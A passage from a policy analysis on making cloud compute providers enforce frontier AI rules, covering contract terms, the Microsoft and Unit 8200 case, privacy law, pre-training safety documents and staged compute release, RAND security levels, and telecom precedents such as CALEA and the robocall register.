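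ITIF does not estimate how many customers would leave. Still, most of these legal conflicts would disappear if each government collected reports under its own law and then decided what to share with its allies.

### What the standard contracts allow

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google publish standard terms for their cloud customers. The table summarizes recent versions.

| | When the provider may use customer content | Main uses it forbids | Notice before suspension |
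|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | To provide or maintain the service, or to obey the law | Illegal activity, violating others' rights, encouraging violence or other serious harm, attacking computer systems | None beyond the notice of suspension itself, for a material breach |
| Microsoft | To provide the service, for limited business purposes such as billing, or to obey the law | Illegal activity, violating others' rights, hacking, spam and malware | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act at once |
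| Google | On the customer's instructions, or to obey the law | Illegal activity, violating others' rights, malware, disrupting services | 24 hours to correct a violation, but none in urgent cases |

All three companies can cut off a customer more freely than they can investigate one. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, the AWS agreement of August 2026 allows suspension "immediately upon notice" if AWS reasonably determines that a customer is in material breach. But AWS would usually have to reach that conclusion without reading the customer's files.

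The companies generally treat usage readings separately from customer content, so they are freer to analyze the readings. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services requires human oversight and access controls, but a lab that only rents chips may not be using those services.

None of the general rules in the table forbids training a large model without safety tests. If a statute did, all three companies could suspend the developer under their existing bans on illegal activity. However, a frontier lab negotiates its own agreement, and outsiders rarely see the terms. The lab may have secured a longer notice period or narrower grounds for suspension.

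### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from a unit of the Israeli military for violating the company's terms. Microsoft said it had done so without opening the unit's files.

After months of concerns from employees and the press about the Israeli military's use of its technology in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of a first review in May. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and had found no evidence that the military had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds.

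In a joint investigation published on August 6, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a massive scale. According to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), the program began in 2022, and by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

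Microsoft's standard terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians. On August 15 the company announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultant. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had consulted the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He said Microsoft had not accessed the military's content at any point.

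These records supported parts of The Guardian's report, showing how much storage the Israeli military used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued other work for the Israeli government. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

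Microsoft's records were evidently more useful for confirming a specific allegation than for discovering the problem. Its first review had found no violation. A storage bill for 11,500 terabytes does not show whether the files are phone calls or satellite images, and it took journalists with sources inside the military to find out which. A cloud company that suspected a lab of skipping safety tests would face much the same limit and would probably need a whistleblower.

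The withdrawal also came too late to keep the recordings from the unit. Microsoft acted seven weeks after the August article, but the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of it, according to the Guardian, as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Berger reports that Israeli outlets quoted military officials as saying they had backed up the data and the cutoff had not damaged their operations.

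A lab in the middle of a training run would find it harder to switch providers. It could copy its half-trained model to another company's storage, but to continue the run it would also have to find thousands of available chips.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company's final report on the case, left the factual findings unchanged. Microsoft had given the military a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. The company is now strengthening the reviews it conducts before signing national security contracts, as The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) also reports. It has opened a channel for employees to report misuse of its technology anonymously. A provider could use such reviews and reporting channels to learn more about AI labs without opening their files.

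A provider that doesn't look at a customer's files can still face legal trouble. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* describes a complaint by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, to Ireland's data protection regulator. The group alleges that processing Palestinians' personal data on Microsoft Azure facilitated war crimes.

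### Whether customer checks conflict with privacy law

Critics of the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal argued that customer checks would break existing privacy law. ITIF noted that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act bars companies from disclosing customers' names, addresses and other records unless an exception applies, and it doubted that the proposed reports would qualify for one. In 2026, Goemans and colleagues wrote that such checks had been "deemed incompatible" with other regulatory regimes, including privacy law. They cited ITIF's comment, which was more cautious, raising "concerns about compliance" and naming consent as one of the exceptions.

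The objection is valid for reports to the government, because an agency cannot override a statute by writing a rule. But a provider can still check a customer's identity and keep the results without disclosing anything. ITIF also points out that banks have legal protection when they report a customer, while cloud companies do not. Congress could authorize the reports and provide that protection in the same law.

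Other objections depend on how many customers the checks would cover. Commerce estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which mostly represents small and medium-sized internet companies, contrasted this with a survey in which banks reported that each review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. The banks in GAO's sample opened business accounts much faster, so the survey probably covered far more complicated customers. The coalition also quoted a presidential advisory committee's 2023 conclusion that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers. That finding has limited bearing on AI labs, because a hacker needs only one small server, which is much easier to rent under a stolen name than 20,000 chips.

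Some in the industry accept narrower checks. The software trade group BSA told the Commerce Department that know-your-customer rules could play an important role if they targeted the most capable models.

Heim and colleagues answer privacy critics by limiting what a provider looks at. They argue that billing records and basic usage data, which providers mostly have already, are enough to estimate a customer's compute and recognize large training runs. Only a few companies would face this scrutiny, and nobody would open their files. This is a persuasive answer to the privacy objection.

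Billing and usage data are still customer records under the Stored Communications Act, so the Act affects what a provider may do with them. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers often keep such data to themselves and hand them over only when existing law requires it, for instance in response to a warrant. Providers can do that today, but then the government learns of a dangerous project only if it already has a reason to ask.

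The reply also fails when a rule concerns what is inside the files. Heim and colleagues find that a provider cannot tell one model from another without seeing the customer's code or data. It can therefore close a lab's account, but it cannot block one model and leave the others running. It would also need to see the code or data to enforce a rule about training data or safety tests.

Goemans and colleagues consider a compromise for catching dangerous uses of finished models. When a cloud company hosts the model itself, software could scan activity and keep logs only if it detected a specific danger, such as work on a pathogen. The company might then inspect those logs if the customer's compute use had also jumped and the customer's stated business did not explain the increase. Scanning the activity of customers who run their own software on rented chips would require advances in confidential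 computing, and Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. If the US government ordered the scanning, the Fourth Amendment would also apply. For a model still in training, a regulator would do better to ask the developer directly for evidence and have the provider check that it had arrived.

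## Proof of safety and security that could be required before a training run

A cloud company can withhold access to its chips until a lab produces certain documents, without opening any of the lab's files. It needs no knowledge of AI to check that a document exists, has the right signature and has not expired. Checking whether the document's claims are true takes much more expertise, so the value of each document depends heavily on who signs it.

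*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that governments let a company assemble the chips for a frontier training run only if it submits to oversight. At first the company would only have to notify the government. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear plant operators write. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as regulators do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Belfield leaves these decisions to governments, but a cloud provider could confirm that a run has been approved before switching on the machines.

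### Six documents a provider could demand

| Document | Who issues it | What it proves | How the provider can check it | When it should expire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to a regulator | The lab, with a receipt from the regulator | The government knows about the run | Ask the regulator to confirm the receipt | When the run outgrows the notified size or moves to another site |
| Published safety framework | The lab | The lab has publicly committed to certain tests and limits | Read it | After a year, or when the lab changes it |
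| Test results for the previous model | The lab or an outside tester | How dangerous the last model was | Compare them with the lab's public report | When the new run uses more compute than the old one |
| Security audit | An independent auditor | Certain protections existed on the audit date | Ask the auditor to confirm it | After a year, or after a breach |
| Plan for tests during training | The lab | The lab has fixed its stopping points in advance | Compare the planned tests with the compute meter | When the run ends |
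| Outside evaluator's statement | An evaluator with access to the lab | Someone else has examined the lab's evidence | Ask the evaluator, and find out who pays it | At the next planned test |

Most of these expiry dates have no basis in current law, although California does require large labs to review their frameworks every year.

A published safety framework is the easiest of the six kinds of proof to obtain and proves the least. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave one of the twelve, xAI, a failing grade. A provider that required only a framework would have accepted xAI along with the labs at the top of the index.

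An evaluator's statement can carry more weight, as recent events at Anthropic suggest. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, so that they could assess its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR do this. A month later METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). METR published this even though it was awkward for a chief executive who was calling for a slowdown. But Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement. If a cloud contract made the evaluator's statement a condition of service, a lab that ended such an arrangement would lose access to the provider's chips.

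### Releasing compute in stages

None of the six documents contains test results for the new model, because the model does not exist until the run is well under way. Results for its predecessor are a partial guide, but labs pay for larger runs because they expect the new model to do things the previous one could not.

A provider could release the reserved compute in allotments. The lab would first receive enough to reach a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. An evaluator would test that copy, and the provider would release the next allotment if the results were satisfactory. Labs already save checkpoints regularly in case a machine fails, so a halt would delay the run and cost money but would not ruin the model.

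The labs' early frameworks suggest how far apart the tests might be. OpenAI's, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever "effective compute" doubled, while Anthropic's called for them whenever it quadrupled. Effective compute counts an improvement in algorithms as if it were extra FLOP. A provider sees only the actual FLOP, so if the lab found a much more efficient training method halfway through, the next test would come too late.

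A half-trained model is also hard to test. It continues text but has not yet learned to follow instructions, so the evaluator has to give a copy some quick extra training first, and may still underestimate its capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) argues that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones. It favors a ceiling on compute, with tests used mainly to decide when to lower it and a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Staged release needs a margin too. If a capability can appear between two checkpoints, the lab should have to stop some way short of the level it considers dangerous.

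A lab can delay a training run to allow more time for security and safeguards. Anthropic recently did so, postponing the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. This makes security a condition for starting the run, but Anthropic alone decides whether the condition has been met.

### An invented run, from reservation to release

Suppose a lab called Tarn, whose last model took 10^26 FLOP to train, plans one that will take three times as much. In March it reserves 100,000 H100 chips from a cloud company for a run starting in June. At 40 percent of their rated speed, the chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so each 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the chips cost $4.8 million a day, or about $417 million for the whole run.

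Tarn sends all six documents with its reservation. The provider notices that the security audit will expire in July and asks for a new one. It also confirms the regulator's receipt. Tarn's contract lets the provider report on the run to the regulator, which avoids the legal ban on volunteering customer records.

The first allotment takes the new model to the size of the old one. On day 29, an evaluator begins testing a checkpoint. Training continues during the test because the contract allows five days' grace to keep the chips from sitting idle. The results resemble those of the previous model, so the evaluator signs and the provider releases the second allotment.

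On day 58 the evaluator tests again, and this time the model gives a novice more help with growing a dangerous virus than Tarn's framework allows at the lab's current level of security, so the evaluator refuses to sign. On day 63 the provider reduces Tarn to 5,000 chips, enough for storage, testing and safety research. The provider would see from its usage readings if Tarn tried to continue a large run on those chips.

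Tarn cannot easily remove the knowledge from the model, so it has to guard the model better. It spends three weeks cutting the number of employees with access to the weights from several hundred to 30 and blocking most connections out of the cluster. The auditor returns to confirm the changes, and the evaluator signs. Training resumes on day 84 and ends on day 108.

Tarn then spends two months teaching the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The evaluator tests the finished version with its safeguards and signs a final statement that includes the model's digital fingerprint. The provider then releases the chips that will serve Tarn's users.

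The provider counted FLOP and checked signatures, both of which it can already do, and never had to judge a biology test. But the three-week halt left 95,000 chips idle at a cost of $96 million, nearly a quarter of the price of the run. If Tarn bears that cost, it has a strong reason to press the evaluator to sign, and if the provider bears it, the provider has a reason to accept a vague statement. An evaluator whom Tarn neither chose nor paid would be better able to resist pressure to sign.

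The scheme would also fail if Tarn had access to other chips. Tarn could copy the checkpoint to its own data center on day 63 and continue training there, or serve the finished model from a cloud company that didn't require a statement. Staged release therefore suits a lab that rents most of its compute from providers with the same rules.

### RAND's five security levels

In the Tarn case, the lab had to prove that the model would be hard to steal. The best-known scale for such a requirement comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In a 2024 report on securing model weights, Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal them and defined five levels of protection, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

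| Security level | Attacker it should probably stop | Typical resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or a disloyal employee | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
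| 5 | The same hackers on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached level 3, but the leading labs appear to have made some progress since. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026 that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier labs at roughly level 3, and describes an April 2026 incident in which unauthorized users reached an unreleased Anthropic model through a contractor's access.

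Anthropic disputes the reviews reported by the Financial Times, saying that RAND carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. But in a risk report in August, Anthropic said that its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers with previously unknown techniques, and that no frontier developer was secure enough for models as capable as Anthropic's.

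A provider that demanded level 4 today would therefore turn away its two largest potential customers. Level 2 would require less than those customers already do. The realistic choice is to require level 3 now and set a fixed date for level 4. Even that would require an agreed audit procedure and auditors qualified to carry it out, neither of which the RAND report created. Reviewers outside a company can only estimate its level, as the argument over Anthropic shows.

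The cloud provider would need an audit too. A model on rented hardware sits in the provider's building, protected by the provider's guards and running on machines that its administrators maintain. A thief who bribed one of those administrators might be able to steal the model without getting past the lab's own security.

### The payment card standard

Card companies have enforced a private security standard by contract for more than 20 years. In 2004 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a common set of rules for any business that handles card numbers. Two years later they founded a council to maintain it. No federal law requires merchants to comply, but Visa and Mastercard require the banks that process card payments to enforce the standard, and the banks write it into their contracts with merchants.

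Larger card merchants must provide more proof of security. A merchant with more than six million Visa transactions a year generally needs an annual on-site assessment, while a small shop completes a self-assessment questionnaire. A merchant that falls short may face fines and could eventually lose the right to take cards. A cloud company would play the role of the merchant's bank, collecting evidence that an assessor has prepared against a standard someone else wrote.

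Verizon, which sells these assessments, reported in 2020 that only 27.9 percent of the organizations it examined in 2019 had remained fully compliant between annual checks, down from 55.4 percent in 2016. Many businesses evidently met the requirements for the assessment and then stopped meeting them.

Some of the worst breaches happened at companies that had recently been certified. Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, was certified in April 2008, and hackers stole data on about 130 million cards from it that year. Target was certified in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing 40 million card numbers from its stores. After the Heartland breach, Visa said that no breached company had ever been compliant at the time of its breach. That may be true, since an investigator who looks hard enough will usually find a lapse, but it means a certificate offered little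 assurance about the following month.

The standard may still have prevented thefts, because it made many merchants stop storing data they did not need, but nobody knows how many. The record suggests that an annual security audit is too infrequent for a lab whose staff and software change every week. Tarn's auditor returned mid-run, which is closer to the frequency the evidence supports.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google obtain their own certifications under the payment card security standard and publish lists of which requirements they meet and which the customer must meet. They could do the same for requirements to secure model weights.

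Banks and card companies lose money to card fraud, so they want the standard to work. A cloud company, however, loses very little if someone steals a customer's model and uses it against a third party. It would have less reason to question a doubtful certificate from a lab that spends billions of dollars with it.

### What labs already have to prove

Labs already produce some of the six documents under existing laws and commitments. The table compares three of these laws and commitments with the White House accord of September 29, 2026 and the legislation that Amodei outlined two months later.

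| | Due before or during training | Outside check | Who can stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published framework, but nothing specific to the run | None required | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same | A new state office receives the filings | Nobody |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a run will pass 10^25 FLOP, and lighter tests at set points | The EU's AI Office, and independent evaluators in most cases | Nobody directly, though the European Commission can keep the model off the market |
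| White House accord, voluntary | Internal monitoring of capabilities and behavior | An auditor | Nobody outside the company |
| Amodei's proposals | A risk assessment when training starts | Official or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the lab | A government agency |

None of the five laws gives cloud companies or chipmakers a role in enforcing these duties. SB 53's main provision on computing power sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster. A provider could still ask for the documents the laws produce, but most arrive too late. SB 53 requires a report on each new model when the lab releases it, after the provider has supplied the compute. The EU notice is the only official document in the table timed to the training run.

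California considered going further with SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have required developers to have safety protocols, security protections and a means of shutdown before training began, and to undergo annual outside audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares the bill's penalties, up to 10 percent of the cost of the compute for a first violation, with those under SB 53, at most $1 million per violation. For Tarn's run, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be about $42 million under SB 1047 and $1 million under SB 53. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also criticizes SB 53 for not requiring an independent audit or specifying which attackers a lab's security should be able to stop.

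The White House accord looks at first like an opening for chipmakers, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the other signatories as leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

- internal monitoring for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking;
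- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a board committee that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems.

Nvidia develops its own models, so it can apply these controls to itself, but none of them involves checking what its customers do. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the signatories as declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to the opposite of making suppliers responsible. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which rent compute to the labs, did not sign. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

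Amodei's position has moved toward control over training. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for government power to block the deployment of dangerous models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a general pacing of progress. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, explains that the government could block an internal training run as well as a release, and calls this close to a license to train.

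Parekh also reports that Amodei now prefers blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards, because this rewards labs for making models safer. In September, Amodei had suggested either this or limiting the compute that labs use for capabilities research. The reason for the change is sensible, but a compute provider cannot measure capabilities the way it can measure compute. Under Amodei's plan, it could enforce an agency's order to stop a run but could not tell when such an order was needed.

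### Whether the documents would be mere paperwork

The main objection to requiring such proof is that nobody yet knows how to test a model well enough for a certificate to mean much. A lab could produce six flawless documents and still train something dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of an OpenAI policy blueprint, which lists obligations without stating the prerequisites they depend on. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules, but concedes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

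Safety cases are especially open to misuse because assessing them requires judgment. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favors letting labs advance when they have a strong safety case, but warns that risk assessment is subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could abuse it. A cloud company could likewise accept a weak safety case to keep a customer.

One remedy is to define what a certificate means before anyone issues one. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US legislation, would give federal agencies and national laboratories six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level. The government already sets such levels for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle pathogens. Six months is optimistic because, although biologists know which pathogens kill people, AI evaluators still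 disagree about how to measure what a model can do.

The usual reply is that even an imperfect statement is useful if someone has to sign and date it, because the signer can be held to account if it is false. SB 53 already forbids labs from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a lab lied in a cloud contract, the provider could also have grounds to end the contract or sue for fraud. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so its investors could sue over a false safety claim that had kept the share price up.

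Experience in other industries supports this reply only moderately. Since 2002, a law has required the chief executives of American public companies to certify their financial reports personally, and those who willfully certify false reports can go to prison. The first chief executive tried under that law, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Assessors are also hard to hold liable. Two banks sued the security firm Trustwave over its alleged role in assessing Target but withdrew their claims within about a week.

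The maximum penalty under SB 53 is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

Liability also works better for specific factual claims than for opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities-filing case, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can be misleading if it leaves out important facts. A lab that wrote "we believe this run is acceptably safe" would therefore risk little if it believed so. It would risk more by writing that on June 3 it ran a named test on a model with a given fingerprint, that the model scored 41 percent, and that 30 employees could access the weights,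 because an investigator could disprove any of those claims that were false.

A provider should therefore ask for statements of the second kind and leave opinions about safety to the evaluator and the regulator. The lab might still choose a poor test, but after an accident, investigators would know which test it chose, when it ran the test and who decided that the result was good enough.

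## How telephone and internet carriers were made to trace, block and disconnect

For most of their history, American telephone companies had to serve anyone who could pay. Since the 1990s, Congress and regulators have also required them to help the police listen to calls, to trace scammers, and to cut off other phone companies. Internet providers have faced similar pressure over piracy. The experience of both industries shows how a government can make a whole industry refuse a customer, and that existing law does little to force such refusals without a specific rule.

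### The duty to serve everyone

A common carrier is a business that must serve all paying customers on equal terms. English courts applied the duty to innkeepers and ferrymen, and American law later extended it to railroads and telegraph companies. The Communications Act of 1934 requires telephone companies to provide service on reasonable request and forbids unreasonable discrimination. The usual justification is that a monopoly's customers can't switch to another provider.

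A carrier that must serve lawful customers and refuse unlawful ones breaks a duty whenever it misjudges a customer. Congress resolved this conflict for illegal gambling in 1961 by taking the decision away from the carrier. It must disconnect a line if a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that the customer uses the line for illegal betting. The carrier is not liable for obeying, and the customer can challenge the disconnection in court.

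Cloud providers have no general duty to serve every customer. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, decided in 1980 that services that process customers' data rather than just carry it were not common carriage. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that even home internet access falls outside the common carrier rules. A cloud company can therefore refuse to serve an AI lab for any reason its contracts and general laws, such as antitrust law, allow.

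That could change. A 2021 Texas law describes the largest social media platforms as common carriers because of their market dominance, and legislators could make the same argument about the five companies that own 71 percent of the world's AI compute. This concentration makes those companies attractive as enforcers, but it is also the classic reason to forbid companies from refusing customers.

The main duties that lawmakers have placed on carriers since then divide the work in different ways:

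| | Wiretap access | Robocall rules | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the duty | Digital networks that police could not easily tap | Scam calls from people whom officials could rarely find | Online piracy of music and films |
| What the carrier must know | Nothing about the customer's conduct | Who its customers are, and which other carriers are on a register | Which accounts copyright owners repeatedly accuse |
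| Who decides that the carrier should act | A judge | The FCC, for removals from the register | The provider, after a private accusation |

### Wiretap access and Salt Typhoon

In the early 1990s the FBI warned that mobile phones, call forwarding and digital switches were making wiretaps harder. Congress responded in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires carriers to design their networks so that they can isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to the police when a court authorizes a wiretap. A court can fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day for lacking this ability. Congress authorized $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment. In 2005 the FCC extended the requirement to broadband providers and many internet phone companies.

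CALEA exempts "information services", including data storage, so it does not appear to cover cloud computing. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created a similar duty for compute by requiring operators to be able to carry out a shutdown, and someone else could have decided when they should do so.

Built-in access is also useful to intruders. In 2024 American officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese government, had broken into several phone companies. The FCC (2025) counts at least eight. The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that police had requested under court orders. A foreign government could use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its spies the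 FBI was watching.

The hackers often entered through known flaws in network equipment that companies had failed to fix, and they could have stolen call records even without the wiretap systems that CALEA required. But those systems gave them something especially valuable to steal.

In January 2025, days before the Biden administration ended, the FCC ruled that CALEA also required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. Under the ruling, a carrier could violate the law by neglecting certain security practices (TLP, *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling*, 2025). The FCC withdrew the ruling in November 2025 by a vote of 2 to 1. The majority called it unlawful and ineffective, and the FCC (2025) said carriers had already strengthened their security while working with the agency. Trade groups for the carriers welcomed the decision,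 arguing that companies needed flexibility to respond to complex threats (USTelecom, *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA*, 2025). Commissioner Gomez disagreed, arguing that the attack had exposed how few incentives companies have to fix security weaknesses (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025).

Gomez has the better argument about incentives, since a carrier bears only part of the harm when a foreign government reads its customers' messages. A cloud company would also bear only part of the harm if a law required it to build a way for inspectors to read a lab's code or model weights, and a hacker used that access to steal those valuable files. Losing billing records or power readings would do much less damage. A government that demanded this deeper access should therefore set and audit security standards for it from the start.

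### A register that every phone company must check

By 2019 Americans were receiving tens of billions of automated calls, or robocalls, a year. Scammers used cheap internet phone services and displayed false numbers, and many were abroad, where American penalties could not easily reach them. Congress passed the TRACED Act that December. Under that law and FCC rules, phone companies now have several duties:

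- Authentication: the company where a call starts attaches a digital signature that states how sure it is that the caller may use the displayed number. This system, called STIR/SHAKEN, works only on internet-based networks.
- Traceback: an industry group asks the company that delivered a suspicious call which company handed it over, and repeats the question along the chain until it finds the source. Each company has 24 hours to answer.
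- Registration: every phone company describes its defenses against illegal calls in the FCC's public Robocall Mitigation Database. Other companies may accept calls directly only from companies that appear there.

Registration gives the FCC its power to disconnect phone companies. *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025) reports that a company removed from the register is effectively cut off from the US phone network. Other carriers only have to check whether a company is listed, not judge whether it carries scams, and their competitors must refuse an unlisted company too. A carrier that accepts an unlisted company's calls can be fined or removed from the register itself.

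The FCC's Enforcement Bureau decides on removals. For ordinary defects in a filing, it sends a notice, then an order giving the company 14 days to fix the problem or defend itself, and only then a removal order. If it considers a violation willful, it can remove the company after a single notice and 10 days.

These deadlines can still add up to a long delay. In September 2025 the bureau notified the company Belthrough that it was carrying suspected illegal calls. TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) reports that the callers were impersonating internet providers and financial institutions. Belthrough never replied, but the bureau did not remove it until March 2026. That was about six months after the notice, long enough for a 145-day AI training run to finish.

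Other companies must act quickly once the order arrives. On September 2, 2026, the FCC (2026) removed 14 companies and gave the rest of the industry two days to start blocking them. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) describes another eight removals on November 13 for failing to answer traceback requests, with the same deadline.

### Results and evasion

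The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) counts over 11,000 filings in the database and over 1,400 removals since January 2025. Most of the removals came from one campaign. In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to correct or defend their filings, and in August 2025 it removed 1,388 whose filings still lacked required information. It did not have to show that any of them had carried an illegal call. It later provisionally reinstated 35 of them on condition that they fix their filings.

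The effect on robocalls is less clear. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019 and 52.8 billion in 2024, but those totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. Better call screening on phones or scammers switching to text messages may explain some of that drop. Most of the removals came later, so neither figure measures their effect. The FCC still cites an estimate that phone scams cost victims $850 million a year.

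Removed companies can return by filing under another name. The FCC suspects that some people are submitting "dummy" filings for companies that do not really exist, so that a removed company can resume calling at once. In July 2026 it proposed holding suspicious filings until staff could review them. It also asked whether companies should have to provide a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay any fine the company owes. A bank would presumably investigate a company before making that promise, and a shell company would need a new letter each time it changed its name.

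The FCC has also come to use the register to protect national security. In December 2025 it told the overseas companies of three Chinese state-owned phone groups to explain, on those grounds, why they should remain on it. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on November 19, 2026, the agency voted to bar several Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers, partly to prevent espionage. Those concerns may well be justified, but they have little to do with how well a company screens out scam calls. Officials would be similarly tempted to use a register of AI developers for purposes other than its original one.

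### How much a phone company must know about its callers

Companies use the register to see which other carriers to refuse, but the company where a call starts must also screen its own customers. Current rules require it to take "affirmative, effective" measures to keep new and renewing customers from making illegal calls, but do not specify which measures.

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The carrier Lingo Telecom had signed the calls with the highest level of assurance that the caller had the right to use the displayed number, relying on what its customer had told it. Lingo paid $1 million to settle the case and agreed to collect company registration documents, proof of address and evidence that each business customer was really operating. A cloud company that accepted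 a lab's safety statements without checking them would make the same mistake.

In *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), the FCC asks whether to replace the general duty with a list of requirements like the one banks use. Phone companies would collect each customer's name, physical address, government identity number and a second phone number. High-volume customers would also have to state why they want the service and which internet address they would call from. Mondaq's *FCC Sets Comment Deadlines in the Expanded Know Your Customer Rulemaking Proceeding* (2026) reports a proposed base penalty of $2,500 per call. At that rate, a company that failed to check a customer who then made 10,000 illegal calls would face a $25 million penalty.

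An industry group asked the FCC to let a phone company rely on checks that another company had already done. The FCC declined for now because it worried that this would create a loophole. The risk is smaller for compute, because a few cloud companies could agree on one thorough check of each large lab. Repeating that check three times would add little.

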